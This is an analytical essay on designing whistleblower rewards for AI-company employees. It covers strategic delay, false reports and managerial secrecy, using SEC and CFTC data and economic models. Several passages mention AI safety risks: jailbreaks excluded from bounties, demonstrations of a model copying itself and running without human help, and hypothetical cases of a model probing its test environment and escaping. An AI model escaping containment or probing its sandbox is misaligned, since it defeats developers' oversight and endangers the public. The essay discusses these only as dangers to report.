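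Strong evidence is especially important here, because a regulator who has seen reassuring results from the company may put the chance of danger at only 1 percent. The earlier table shows that informants who raise false alarms about 10 percent of safe models are then of no use. Suppose instead that the employee brings internal test records, and that such records would raise false alarms about only 1 percent of safe models. The regulator then raises its estimate of the chance of danger to 45 percent and halts the release, and the alarm is worth almost $300 million. A program that rewards reports of undisclosed capabilities might therefore gain more from protecting employees who hand over records than from offering a larger reward.

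Novelty alone should not earn a payment. If a developer hides that its next model is excellent at chess, the news might interest competitors, but it would not change any safety decision. Under the chip-smuggling bill, a report's usefulness also affects the reward, but only by determining what percentage of the fine the person reporting receives.

One workable rule would be to publish a list of dangerous capabilities and pay for a report when government testers confirm that a model has a listed capability its developer has not reported. Nobody would have to prove a violation or estimate the harm averted. However, the testers would need access to the model, and the list would have gaps, as Hanson's list of offenses does. OpenAI's safety bounty considers unlisted problems case by case. A public program could do the same, but payment would then be less certain.

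Few people seem to have worked out such a scheme. The forum post on safety bounties briefly supports large payments for exposing serious AI risks that companies keep private, such as a lab building highly autonomous systems without proper regard for safety. It also proposes bounties for showing, in a controlled setting, that a feared capability is real, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, but calls this idea "very underdeveloped." These bounties would reward outsiders for discovering capabilities the developer may not know about, whereas an employee would usually be revealing something the company had already found.

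### Who sets the price?

One objection to using bug bounties as a model is that the company decides which reports to buy, how much to pay and whether anyone else learns about the flaw, and its interests differ from the public's. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage, of which the company would bear $10 million. Reporting the flaw is worth up to $1 million to society but only $100,000 to the company.

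The scope of a bounty can reflect the company's interests too. According to the forum post, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public program because they are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes." That makes sense for a company buying information to repair things, but a regulator would want to know about a jailbreak that no one can fix before a release, and a hospital would want to know before it adopts the model. The post also criticizes the rule that an attack must work half the time, since a terrorist group needs to succeed only once. An attack that works one time in ten succeeds after ten attempts on average, which may cost the attacker almost nothing.

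Researchers outside these programs may lose access to the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, and noted that more than 350 AI researchers had signed a letter asking for protection. It called on Congress to expand a Defense Department bounty program, which covered only security flaws in AI models, to include unsafe behavior. Developers have since started or expanded their own bounties, which addresses part of the complaint, but they still decide which research to allow.

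Companies have good reasons to run their own programs. They can quickly check a report against the actual system, and they are usually the only ones who can fix it. Some secrecy is also sensible, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers until the company dealt with it.

But secrecy also limits how many decisions the information can improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. If a participant found a weakness that other developers' models shared, those developers would learn of it only if OpenAI told them. A legislature could require bounty agreements to allow confidential reports to a regulator, which could warn other developers without publishing the method.

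## Do informants wait for the harm to grow?

A warning about an AI model is most useful before the company tests or releases it. But a reward based on the penalty usually grows as the violation continues. This gives the informant a reason to put off reporting until the reward is larger, which is called strategic delay.

### Why a share of the recovery encourages delay

*Whistle Blowing* (Depoorter and De Mot, 2004) models the False Claims Act and finds that when rewards depend on the amount recovered, informants let a fraud run longer than is best for society.

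A short delay in reporting can benefit society, since a few more weeks inside the company might produce the documents that prove the fraud. But once the extra evidence is worth less than the extra losses, the informant should report. Even then, a relator has a financial reason to keep waiting, because with triple damages each further dollar of false claims adds $3 to what the company may owe and, if the government joins the suit, 45 to 75 cents to the relator's share.

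Competition should shorten the wait, because an informant who hesitates may lose the whole reward to a colleague. Depoorter and De Mot think competition only partly corrects the problem. Stigma and lost job prospects discourage colleagues from reporting too, so someone who is willing to report has less reason to hurry.

### When does waiting pay?

Suppose the reward grows at a yearly rate of g. There is a yearly risk, h, that someone else reports first and takes the reward, and the informant discounts later money at a rate of r. Waiting for one month adds about g/12 to the reward. It also brings a risk of about h/12 of losing everything, and the delay in payment costs another r/12. The informant therefore gains by waiting as long as

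g > h + r

If the reward grows by 50 percent a year, the annual risk that someone else reports first is 20 percent and the discount rate is 5 percent, the informant waits, because the reward's growth exceeds the risk and the discount rate combined (25 percent). After a year, a $1 million reward would grow to $1.5 million. With an 80 percent chance of still being first, the expected reward is $1.2 million, which is worth about $1.14 million today.

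If the agency cuts the reward by 25 percent for each year of delay, growth under the monthly rule falls from 50 percent to 25 percent, and the informant no longer gains by waiting. Over a full year, compounding makes the cut more effective, and the delayed reward is worth only $857,000 today.

*Making Crime Pay* (Scheetz and Wall, 2019) describes a whistleblower who first contacted lawyers in 1987, when a fraud had done $13.1 million of damage. By the time he filed a False Claims Act suit in 1990, the damage had grown by 47 percent a year to $41.5 million. The case settled in 1994 for $59.5 million, and his 22.5 percent share came to $13.4 million, more than the entire damage in 1987. If he had filed that year and the settlement had been proportionally smaller, he would have received about $4.2 million. The delay increased his reward, but these figures don't establish whether he delayed for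 that reason.

The rule so far leaves out the personal cost of reporting. An employee whose colleague reports first loses the reward but also avoids that cost, so being beaten is less of a loss. Waiting then pays as long as

g > (h + r) × (1 − C / pR)

where C is the personal cost and pR is the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it. For an employee who would lose $2 million and can expect $2.5 million on average, the reward has to grow by only 5 percent a year, not 25 percent, to make waiting worthwhile. This is another reason why a race among frightened colleagues may be slow.

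An employee may also gain by waiting when the reward isn't growing. Suppose the same employee expects to sell shares in a tender offer in six months, which would reduce the personal cost of reporting from $2 million to $500,000. Reporting today is worth $500,000 on average, while reporting after the sale is worth about $1.76 million, even with a 10 percent risk that someone else reports first. A law that stopped companies from punishing whistleblowers through their equity would remove this reason to wait.

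### Do people say they would wait?

Scheetz and Wall began with an experiment on office workers and managers. They asked participants when they would report a fraud to someone outside the company. They varied whether the fraud was above or below $1 million and whether participants knew about the reward provisions in the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's program.

The researchers had predicted that knowing about the rewards would make participants less inclined to delay reporting, but it seemed to make them more inclined to do so. The results suggest that managers in particular may wait to report a fraud that is too small to qualify for an award, which would give it time to grow.

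The researchers then held open-ended interviews, which suggested that some of this waiting may come from a misunderstanding. The SEC's $1 million threshold applies to the sanctions, but people thought it applied to the size of the fraud, even after reading the provision. A $600,000 fraud can qualify immediately if the company has to give up the $600,000 and pay an equal fine.

In a second experiment, Scheetz and Wall gave accountants clearer information about the rules. The accountants were more cautious and wanted to see whether an internal report worked before going to the SEC. Sixteen participants in the study said they would never report, apparently because they feared losing their jobs or facing other retaliation.

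These answers may exaggerate how long people would wait, because an imagined fraud has no real victims and no real colleague who might report it first. The finding about the threshold is still a useful warning for AI laws. If California copied the SEC's threshold, an employee who knew of one violation couldn't receive a reward until there was another.

### Awards that agencies have cut for delay

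In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted awards in 31 cases and cut eight awards for unreasonable delay. The law firm Outten & Golden counts three such cuts the year before. The SEC may have become stricter about delay, so the increase doesn't necessarily show that informants are waiting longer.

In several orders from 2026, the agency gave the length of the delay:

| SEC order | Award | Delay | What else the informant did |
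|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | More than $300,000 | About 33 months | Reported internally, and went to the SEC only after leaving the job |
| June 25 | About $20 million | About 10 months | Reported internally |
| July 8 | About $3.5 million | At least 27 months | Waited about a year after learning of the program and hiring a lawyer |

On July 7 the SEC also awarded about $1 million to someone who waited too long and so lost the presumption of eligibility for the full 30 percent.

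Another informant argued that their delay in reporting was minimal and harmed nobody. The SEC rejected this in its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026) because the fraud was continuing during the delay. The agency weighed the informant's hardships against the delay and awarded about $1.2 million to the informant and a partner. It awarded about $200,000 to another pair, one of whom had also delayed.

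The CFTC, which polices derivatives markets, also cuts awards for late reporting. In June 2019 it reduced an award to about $2.5 million, according to Orrick's *CFTC awards a reduced $2.5 million to whistleblower after reporting delay* (2019). In May 2025 the CFTC (2025) awarded about $700,000 to someone who had delayed reporting and taken part in the misconduct.

Agencies rarely reveal how much a delay reduces an award. The SEC blacks out the percentages in its published orders, so an employee considering waiting can't look up the usual reduction. The $83 million award in the Merrill Lynch case gives a rough idea. It was 20 percent of the penalty, and Scheetz and Wall report that the SEC said it would have been higher without the delay. The maximum award, 30 percent, would have been $124.5 million, although the delay may not explain the whole difference.

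For a sole informant, the largest possible cut is from 30 percent to the legal minimum of 10 percent. In the worked example, where waiting adds about 14 percent a year to the value of the reward, the informant would have to wait about eight years to make up for that cut. A cut this large should deter most people from waiting, if they expect it.

### Greed, fear and trying to fix the problem

An agency can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the informant was waiting for more money. The person who received $3.5 million waited at least 27 months but seems to have known about the program for only the last 12 or so, and so could hardly have spent the first 15 waiting for the award to grow. The final year looks more suspicious, but the informant could have spent it gathering evidence with the lawyer.

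Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. Michael Bacon, the bank's former head of security, raised the alarm internally before leaving in 2014, and gave information to the SEC and other agencies after the scandal became major news in 2016. According to American Banker's *SEC slashed offer to Wells Fargo whistleblower by $125M*, the SEC proposed an award of $179.5 million in July 2024, then reduced it to $54.5 million in May 2025. In its order, the SEC criticized him for knowing about the misconduct for years without telling the agency while investors were still being harmed.

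Delay may not explain the whole $125 million reduction. It came two weeks after the Senate confirmed a new SEC chief, Paul Atkins, who had sharply criticized the program, and Bacon's lawyer says the agency keeps changing its reasons. Bacon is appealing. His lawyer also complains that employees can't tell whether an internal report will earn them credit or get them "dinged for delay." Under the SEC's rules, months spent trying to persuade managers can count both for and against an informant.

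Many informants could face this conflict. *Call on AI Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to address the problem within their organization. Most of the named whistleblowers in AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* also went to their employer first. One of them, Shane Jones of Microsoft, raised concerns internally about violent and harmful pictures from an AI image generator before going to regulators and the public.

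At least 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of those first reports went to someone inside the organization, so a regulator may have heard much later. Few of the whistleblowers used a channel that could have paid them, so most had no growing reward to wait for. Even so, as many as a third may have taken more than a year to report.

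Fear of retaliation was a deterrent for at least 43 percent of these whistleblowers, social pressure for at least 47 percent, and doubt that anyone would act for at least 40 percent. People who never reported may have been even more afraid or doubtful.

The evidence doesn't show what proportion of delays are strategic. My reading is that fear, doubt and internal reporting are common causes, and that waiting for a larger reward is a real temptation that few informants would admit to.

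### Which remedies work?

The False Claims Act pays only the first relator to file over a given set of facts, according to Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Question of the Week* (2025), so an informant who waits can lose the reward to someone who files sooner. The SEC's program has a similar effect, because information the agency already has no longer counts as original. An informant can also lose the reward by waiting until SEC staff ask about the matter, because a report made after that no longer counts as voluntary, according to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*.

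How much the competition to report first speeds up reporting depends on how many other people know and how likely each one is to report. If the reward grows by 50 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, an informant gains by waiting unless the risk that someone else reports first exceeds 45 percent a year. Five colleagues who each have a 10 percent yearly chance of reporting are enough to exceed that threshold. If fear lowers each person's chance to 2 percent, it takes 23 colleagues.

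The table shows what a $1 million reward would be worth today to an informant who plans to wait a year before reporting. The informant gains by waiting only if that value is above $1 million.

| Rule | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|
| Later informants receive as much as the first | $1.43 million |
| Only the first is paid, with a 20 percent risk of being beaten | $1.14 million |
| The same, with a 25 percent cut for the delay | $857,000 |
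| The same, but the reward stops growing once the informant knows of the violation | $762,000 |
| Only the first is paid, with a 50 percent risk of being beaten | $714,000 |
| No reward after six months | $0 |

A strict deadline is the strongest deterrent to waiting, but it removes the financial incentive for anyone who misses it. With a six-month deadline, an employee who was at first too frightened to report would have no financial reason to report in the seventh month, even if the danger was growing.

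Cuts can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose an agency offers $15 million to the employee in the worked example, whose reporting threshold is $12.2 million. If the employee spends a year worrying about retaliation and the agency then cuts the offer by 25 percent, it drops to $11.25 million, which is below the threshold. A cut meant to stop people from profiting by delay would then prevent a report from someone who delayed only out of fear.

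The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2018) proposed guidance on what counts as unreasonable delay. The agency also considered something close to a deadline, a presumption that waiting more than 180 days was unreasonable, but dropped it in 2020 after deciding that cases varied too much. According to passages quoted by Zuckerman Law, the SEC may excuse time an informant spends on illness, checking facts, finding a lawyer in order to stay anonymous, or pursuing the matter internally while the company is diligently investigating. It also considers whether the informant stood to profit from the delay. This approach is fairer to frightened or careful people than a deadline, but they have to report before they learn whether the agency accepts their excuse.

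A more precise option is to freeze the reward, so that the agency ignores any penalties and illegal profits that built up after the informant learned of the violation. In one case that Scheetz and Wall describe, most of the illegal profit the SEC recovered came from misconduct after the whistleblower knew about it, so freezing would have excluded most of the money used to calculate the award. Informants would gain nothing by letting the harm grow, but those who delayed out of fear would keep the original amount. It can be hard to prove when an informant found out, though this may be easier at an AI company, where test logs and internal messages are often dated.

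Employees may also delay going to the SEC to give their company a chance to fix the problem. Under the SEC's rules, an employee who reports internally and then goes to the agency within 120 days is credited with the date of the internal report, so a colleague who goes to the agency in the meantime doesn't count as first. But the ten-month delay in the $20 million case was far longer than 120 days, and the rule doesn't help someone who waits a year because managers keep promising to act.

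Agencies can also pay later informants for what they add. The CFTC (2024) awarded nearly $4 million to two whistleblowers in the same case. The one who came forward earlier received more, and the other was rewarded for reporting that the misconduct had continued. Paying later informants slightly weakens the incentive to report first, but it gives people a reason to report even if someone else already has.

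When informants wait because they are afraid or unsure, better protection and advice may do more than any change to the reward. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously and setting up a service to help them decide whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An engineer who isn't sure what the law requires could then get an answer in days instead of spending months looking for proof.

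### When the harm arrives all at once

A billing fraud usually grows month by month, but an AI model may do no damage until the day it escapes. In that case, the penalty jumps from zero to its full amount.

In the escape example, an employee who gives a timely warning earns no share of a penalty, but one who stays silent might. Suppose that without a warning there is a 30 percent chance of an escape within a year, and that the escape would break a rule and lead to a $250,000 reward. An employee who stays silent and has an 80 percent chance of being the first to report the escape can expect about $57,000 in today's money. Cutting the reward by 25 percent for delay would lower this to about $43,000, which is still more than the warning would earn. Zindell's early warning to the SEC also earned him nothing.

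Only a payment for early warnings can remove the incentive to wait. Any payment above $57,000 would make warning more profitable than waiting, but persuading someone to risk a $2 million loss would take far more.

An employee who waits for an accident is also more likely to lose the reward than one who waits for a fraud to grow. An escape that reaches another company may become public within days, as it did when Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Investigators would then start asking questions, and under a rule like the SEC's, an employee could not claim a reward for answering a request they had already sent. If the chance of reporting first were only 20 percent, the expected reward for silence would drop from $57,000 to about $14,000. Few people would let a dangerous model escape for that amount, especially if they thought someone might get hurt.

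Honest doubt is probably a more common reason for delay in AI. An engineer who sees a model probing the limits of its test environment may want another week of logs before accusing anyone. In a fraud case, an extra week usually does little harm. But if the company is about to run a more capable model in the same environment, that model could escape during the extra week.

The 120 days that the SEC allows after an internal report would be too long for such a case. An AI program could instead let an employee file a short warning immediately and add the evidence later, with the original date still counting for the reward. The employee could then take time to confirm the problem without losing their place to someone who reports it sooner. For an immediate danger, the program could require employees to warn the regulator on the same day they warn the company.

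Whether informants wait also depends on the type of reward. Information about an unreleased model can lose value quickly, because a report is most useful before the regulator decides on the release. An information-based reward that followed this value would shrink with time, so the informant would have no reason to wait. A harm-based reward could encourage waiting if officials based it on the danger at the time of the report. An employee who expected the next version of a model to be twice as dangerous might earn more by waiting to report that version.

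Many people at an AI company may have the same information, which should strengthen the incentive to report first. But if ten engineers have read the same test results, each may assume that another will report. They could also agree to wait together, which would remove most of the risk that someone else reports first. Paying only the first informant makes such an agreement fragile, because any of the ten could break it and take the whole reward.

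Colleagues can use the same rules to report together. The SEC treats people who submit information jointly as a single whistleblower and divides the award equally unless they ask for a different split. Some people might rather share an award than report alone.

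## Do larger rewards bring false reports or make companies hide information?

A reward large enough to persuade a frightened engineer to report a problem may also tempt someone else to make a false report. In 2014 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, partly because they expected malicious reports. British critics also feared employees would stop raising problems inside their companies.

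### When does lying pay?

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) includes punishment for lying, which Givati's treatment of false reports leaves out. In its basic model, an employee sees whether the company broke the law and then decides whether to accuse it. The employee collects the reward if the court finds the company liable, and pays a penalty for a false accusation if the court clears it. The court sometimes convicts innocent companies and clears guilty ones.

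Leaving retaliation aside, accusing the company pays if

chance the court finds the company liable × reward > chance it clears the company × penalty for lying

Suppose courts find 80 percent of guilty companies and 10 percent of innocent ones liable, and employees whose companies are cleared face a penalty for lying equivalent to $1 million. On average, an honest employee gains by reporting if the reward is above $250,000, while a liar gains only if it is above $9 million. Any reward between those amounts brings in true reports and no invented ones.

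The range depends on the courts:

| Courts | Guilty companies found liable | Innocent companies found liable | Rewards that bring only true reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 10% | $250,000 to $9 million |
| Equally skilled, but demand more proof | 55% | 3% | $818,000 to $32 million |
| Equally skilled, but accept less proof | 95% | 40% | $53,000 to $1.5 million |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | $667,000 to $1.5 million |

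Rewards of $500,000 and $3 million both work in the first row, but $500,000 is too small if courts demand more proof, and $3 million attracts liars if they accept less. A legislature therefore can't set the reward first and leave the standard of proof to judges, especially since judges may become more skeptical of a witness who stands to earn millions. Buccirossi and colleagues think concern about the credibility of paid witnesses is one reason antitrust officials at the Justice Department opposed rewards for reporting cartels. They find the objection odd, because a cartel usually has many other members who could testify unpaid. At an AI company, test logs could also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a paid witness.

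False reports weaken deterrence most when courts are inaccurate. In the last row, a $3 million reward leads employees to accuse the company whether or not it breaks the law. The company then has a 60 percent chance of a fine if it breaks the law and a 40 percent chance if it obeys. With a $1 million fine, breaking the law adds only $200,000 to the expected penalty, so any violation worth more than that is profitable. If employees made only true reports, the company would give up violations worth up to $600,000.

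Retaliation makes it harder to encourage honest reports without also encouraging false ones, because the reward has to compensate for it. Buccirossi and colleagues assume that a company retaliates equally against honest and lying employees, which discourages liars too. But a liar who has already been fired has less to lose. Suppose an honest employee would lose $2 million by reporting and a liar would lose nothing. With accurate courts, a penalty of about $286,000 and a reward of about $2.6 million would be enough to get the honest employee to report and deter the liar. With unreliable courts, the penalty would have to be at least $4 million and the reward $6 million. Hardly anyone could pay a $4 million penalty, so Buccirossi and colleagues recommend criminal punishment for people who fabricate evidence. They also advise countries with unreliable courts not to introduce rewards at all.

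A regulator that can't run its own tests on an AI model would be much like a weak court. Giving the regulator access to the AI model and the original logs would help at any reward size, because better accuracy is the only change that always helps in the paper's model.

Punishment is much less useful against mistakes than against lies. An engineer who warns that an AI model might escape has not necessarily said anything false if it then behaves perfectly. In the basic economic model, that engineer would be punished whenever the company was cleared, although a fuller version includes a separate trial over whether the employee lied. A law could punish someone who forges a log without punishing a sincere prediction. Even then, a large bounty may lead people "to view honest conduct as suspicious," as the legal scholar Amanda Rose wrote in 2014 in a passage that Buccirossi and colleagues quote.

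### How many tips lead to an award?

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and made awards to 47 people. The following year it received about 27,000 tips and made awards to 48.

Tips grew faster than those totals imply. According to the SEC, the two people who sent more than 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024 sent about 12,000 the next year. Excluding their tips, the total rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

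Larger awards are an unlikely explanation, since the average award shrank over the same period. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 percent more than a year earlier. If that total includes the whistleblower tips, the remaining complaints also grew by about a third.

None of these figures measures false reports. A true tip may concern a small violation, repeat something the agency already knows, or arrive when its staff are busy with other cases. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025. The reasons it gives for denials include that the information never reached its investigators or that they didn't use it.

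### When a report costs almost nothing to write

AI can make it profitable to send in unchecked reports even if the reward doesn't increase. Suppose it costs 10 cents to have a model write a plausible bug report, and one such report in a thousand earns $500. Each report brings in 50 cents on average, so sending thousands of them is profitable even though nearly all are worthless.

As submissions to HackerOne surged, the valid share stayed about the same, so invalid reports rose from roughly 20,000 to 35,000 a month within a year. Valid reports grew at about the same rate, and AI tools probably helped produce many of those too.

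Google froze one category of report in response to low-quality AI submissions. Intel gave no reason when it stopped paying for reports, so AI may not have been the cause.

A public program for reporting AI dangers would probably receive mass-produced false reports from outsiders within days. False insider reports are harder to mass-produce because they need details about a company's models and staff to be convincing. Logs are becoming easier to forge, but a regulator can ask the developer for the originals.

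### Reading a false report and acting on one

If an agency spends half an hour on each of 27,000 tips a year, at $150 an hour, reading them costs about $2 million a year. In the earlier example of a regulator deciding on a release, wrongly halting a safe model cost $150 million, as much as 74 years of reading tips. A program can therefore tolerate many useless reports if its staff rarely act on them.

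A large number of tips can delay an urgent warning. If 150 tips arrive each working day and the staff can read 100, the backlog after four weeks is 1,000 tips, or two weeks' work. The staff would then read a warning about a test scheduled for next week too late, unless someone moved it to the front of the queue. A reward program could ask informants when they expect the danger and what evidence they have, and use the answers to decide which reports to read first.

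False reports also cost the companies they accuse. *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies* (Kuang, Lee and Qin, 2021) found that companies facing allegations filed with regulators paid significantly higher audit fees, whether or not the allegations had substance. Auditors do seem to have distinguished between true and false allegations, since they were more likely to criticize a company's internal controls when the allegation was substantiated than when it was frivolous. The accused companies may have differed from others in ways that would have raised their fees anyway.

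A company might also pay to settle a false accusation. De Mot and Mungan describe an older argument by Howse and Daniels that opportunistic informants could force settlements from companies that fear bad publicity. A program that requires informants to keep their reports secret reduces that risk, because an informant who threatens a scandal is no longer eligible for a reward.

Protection from retaliation can invite false reports even without a reward. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work may file a complaint to make dismissal harder. De Mot and Mungan cite a 2020 study by Mechtenberg and colleagues that predicts this. In its experiment, protection increased reporting but did not produce the expected increase in deterrence, perhaps because the participants who played prosecutors took the reports less seriously. The AI bills in Congress, which offer protection without payment,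 could have the same problem.

Buccirossi and colleagues object to the suggestion that protection start only after a court has ruled on the report, because a case can take years and the company could retaliate freely in the meantime. Under that rule, an AI company employee who holds unsold shares would be unprotected when protection matters most.

### Why a manager might keep a defect secret

Rewards can also affect what a company tells its employees. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by accounting researchers Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can fix it or report it to a regulator. With moderate rewards, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect and sometimes reports it. With very large rewards, the manager says nothing because he or she expects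 the worker to report the defect.

Some invented figures show how the switch happens. Suppose repairing the defect would save the company $600,000, while a report would cost it $3 million in fines and delays. If there is a 10 percent chance that the worker reports instead of making the repair, telling the worker is worth

0.9 × $600,000 − 0.1 × $3 million = $240,000

to the company on average. If a larger reward raises the chance of a report to 20 percent, the same calculation gives a loss of $120,000. The manager then keeps quiet, nobody fixes the defect and nobody reports it. The change happens when the chance of a report passes about 17 percent.

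The enforcement models supported high fines partly because they allow smaller rewards, but high fines give managers another reason for secrecy. If a report would cost the company $6 million, the manager would keep quiet once the chance of a report passed 9 percent.

Zheng gives Theranos as an example of the harm that secrecy can do. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, tightly controlled information about the company's faulty blood-testing machines, so employees struggled to tell how serious the problems were. But McCombs School of Business doesn't show that Holmes was reacting to whistleblower rewards. A company that is deceiving its investors has other reasons to hide information from its staff.

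A manager might also avoid learning about defects. *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* (Nan) models a manager who chooses how accurate the company's early-warning system will be. A manager who wants to maximize the company's value would choose a system that detects every defect if nobody could blow the whistle, but may prefer a less accurate one if someone could. *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) predicts that stronger incentives for whistleblowers reduce misconduct but lead managers to distort what they tell employees, which can make the company less efficient.

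### What this could mean inside an AI developer

An AI developer could respond to larger rewards by showing the results of a hacking evaluation to three people instead of ten, describing them vaguely to everyone else, or running fewer evaluations. Running fewer would do the most harm, because then even an honest safety team wouldn't know about the danger.

Restricting who sees the results would make a report much less likely. Earlier, a $635,000 reward and a $4 million fine led about 13 percent of employees to report a real violation. If each employee decides independently, the chance that at least one reports is 75 percent when ten people know and 34 percent when only three do. The company would also lose the help of the other seven, who might have repaired the test environment.

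Outsiders would struggle to prove that a developer had restricted access to results to avoid whistleblowers. Developers have good security reasons not to circulate a working jailbreak or a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and they could give the same reasons for hiding an embarrassing result.

A law could instead penalize secrecy. Suppose managers had to record serious test results and pass them to a named safety team, and hiding a result carried an expected penalty of $500,000. In the example with a $3 million loss, the manager would then tell the worker as long as the chance of a report was below about 31 percent, up from 17 percent without the penalty. The law would need to specify which evaluations a company must run. Otherwise, managers would have a reason to run fewer.

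We don't know how close AI rewards are to the level at which managers stop sharing information. Nan and Zheng's result and the other two are all theoretical. A share of a California fine is far less than an AI employee risks losing by reporting, so it would probably change few managers' behavior. The multimillion-dollar rewards that could persuade such an employee to report are more concerning.

### Do outside rewards replace internal reports?

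Employees can also keep problems from managers, because if the company fixes a problem after an internal report, there may be no penalty left for a regulator to share. Iwasaki models an employee who expects the company to commit a crime and can first tell an honest compliance department. If the company goes ahead anyway, the employee can report the crime to a regulator for a reward.

With no reward, the employee won't go to the regulator, so the company has no reason to listen to an internal warning. A moderate reward makes the threat of an outside report believable, which makes an internal warning more effective. A very large reward makes the employee hope the crime goes ahead.

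Iwasaki works through an example in which the crime does 120 units of harm, the company's penalty is 50 and the employee suffers 12 from knowing that the crime happened. The personal cost of going to the regulator is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 13. Applying his formulas to several rewards gives these results:

| Expected reward | Employee reports internally | Employee would report a crime to the regulator | Company commits the crime |
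|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 14% | 38% | 78% |
| 10 | 21% | 77% | 53% |
| 13 | 18% | 100% | 41% |
| 15 | 12% | 100% | 44% |
| 18.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Internal reporting peaks at a reward of 10, but the best reward for society is 13, because the extra reports to the regulator deter more crimes than the lost internal reports would have prevented. Above 13, every employee would already report a crime to the regulator, so raising the reward further only discourages internal warnings.

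The compliance department in this model is incorruptible, which is a big assumption because at an AI company the department may answer to the executive who wants to release the AI system. The employee in the model also knows that a crime is coming, whereas an engineer with a worrying test result may only suspect a danger. Talking to a colleague may be the quickest way to find out whether the suspicion is right.

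The available data suggest that rewards have not ended internal reporting. Of 107 employees who filed federal qui tam suits between 2007 and 2010, 96 had first gone to a supervisor or compliance department, according to a survey that Iwasaki cites. Most recipients of SEC awards had also reported internally first. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, Iwasaki's CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of his research, suggests that employees do this partly because a compliance department needs less evidence than a regulator does, so they can often report internally much sooner.

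However, these surveys only include people who eventually went outside the company, so they leave out employees whose internal reports solved the problem. They also don't show whether internal reporting was more common before rewards existed. Companies' internal hotline records may provide better data. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Such records could show whether employees reported less internally after the SEC began offering rewards, particularly at companies where a large award was likely.

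Investors don't seem to have expected rewards to do companies much harm. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study that found companies' valuations rose on average around events that made the rules creating the SEC program more likely. The gains were larger at companies that had lobbied against the rules, especially those with poor compliance programs. This is evidence about the expected effect on shareholders, who might benefit from less fraud even if internal reporting declined.

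### Would companies avoid hiring likely informants?

A company could also turn away applicants who seem likely to report it. In De Mot and Mungan's model, an employer compares the profit a worker would add with the penalty it expects if the worker reports a violation.

Suppose an employer plans to break a rule and faces a $1 million penalty if someone reports it. If a reward makes a new engineer 30 percent likely to report the violation, the expected penalty from hiring that engineer is $300,000. The employer would hire an engineer who adds $500,000 to its profits but not one who adds $200,000. In the second case, society loses the engineer's work and the violation goes ahead unreported.

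De Mot and Mungan conclude that the best reward is lower when rewards strongly affect hiring but not misconduct. They also find that basing the reward on a worker's productivity works better than basing it on the employer's gain from breaking the law. The reward can be larger for a more productive worker because the employer will still want to hire them.

AI engineers should therefore be fairly safe from this effect under current state laws. An engineer who adds $2 million to a developer's profits is worth hiring even if they are certain to file a report that leads to a $1 million fine. But if a report could also cause a delay that costs $50 million, a 10 percent chance of a report would have an expected cost of more than $5 million. The developer might then prefer a less talented engineer who seems more loyal.

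The paper has no data on whether employers do this. De Mot and Mungan point out that managers have strong reasons to hide such a practice, though former whistleblowers' difficulty finding work is consistent with it.

### Choosing among the remedies

Perjury rules work best against people who invent evidence. The SEC's program and the chip-smuggling bill both require informants to swear that their information is true. A reward program for AI reports could require the same oath for statements of fact, such as what a log recorded or who saw it, and let informants give their opinion of the danger without risking prosecution.

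The SEC can permanently ban someone from its award program for making three or more frivolous award claims, and it banned five people in fiscal 2025. But the rule covers only award claims, so a person can send thousands of useless tips without triggering it. A program that rewards reports about AI could also limit how many unverified reports one person can file. Someone who has been wrong three times may eventually see a real danger, so the program should still let banned people send warnings without pay.

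A refundable filing deposit would be more effective against mass-produced reports. If the program kept a $20 deposit whenever a report was worthless, the sender of the 10-cent bug report would lose almost $20 on average instead of gaining 40 cents. An engineer who put the chance of getting the deposit back at 80 percent would expect to lose only $4 of it on average.

The deposit would do little to deter a serious liar. If a false report has a 1 percent chance of winning $10 million, the deposit would have to be about $101,000 to make it unprofitable, and many honest employees couldn't pay that. A small deposit for outsiders, with an exemption for employees who provide internal documents, seems more sensible. The program should also refund people who made a reasonable mistake, and it shouldn't wait for the deposit before reading an urgent warning.

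The SEC can raise an award if the employee also reported internally, which is meant to protect the company's chance to repair the problem, but it doesn't require internal reporting. Many companies wanted a requirement. Buccirossi and colleagues oppose one because it would give a guilty manager the chance to buy the employee's silence. Suppose the employee loses nothing by reporting internally, the penalty for lying equals the reward, courts are accurate, and the fine is $1 million. The reward would then have to exceed $1.33 million to make a report worth more to the employee than the largest bribe the company would offer. Because that reward is larger than the fine, it would create a risk of staged violations.

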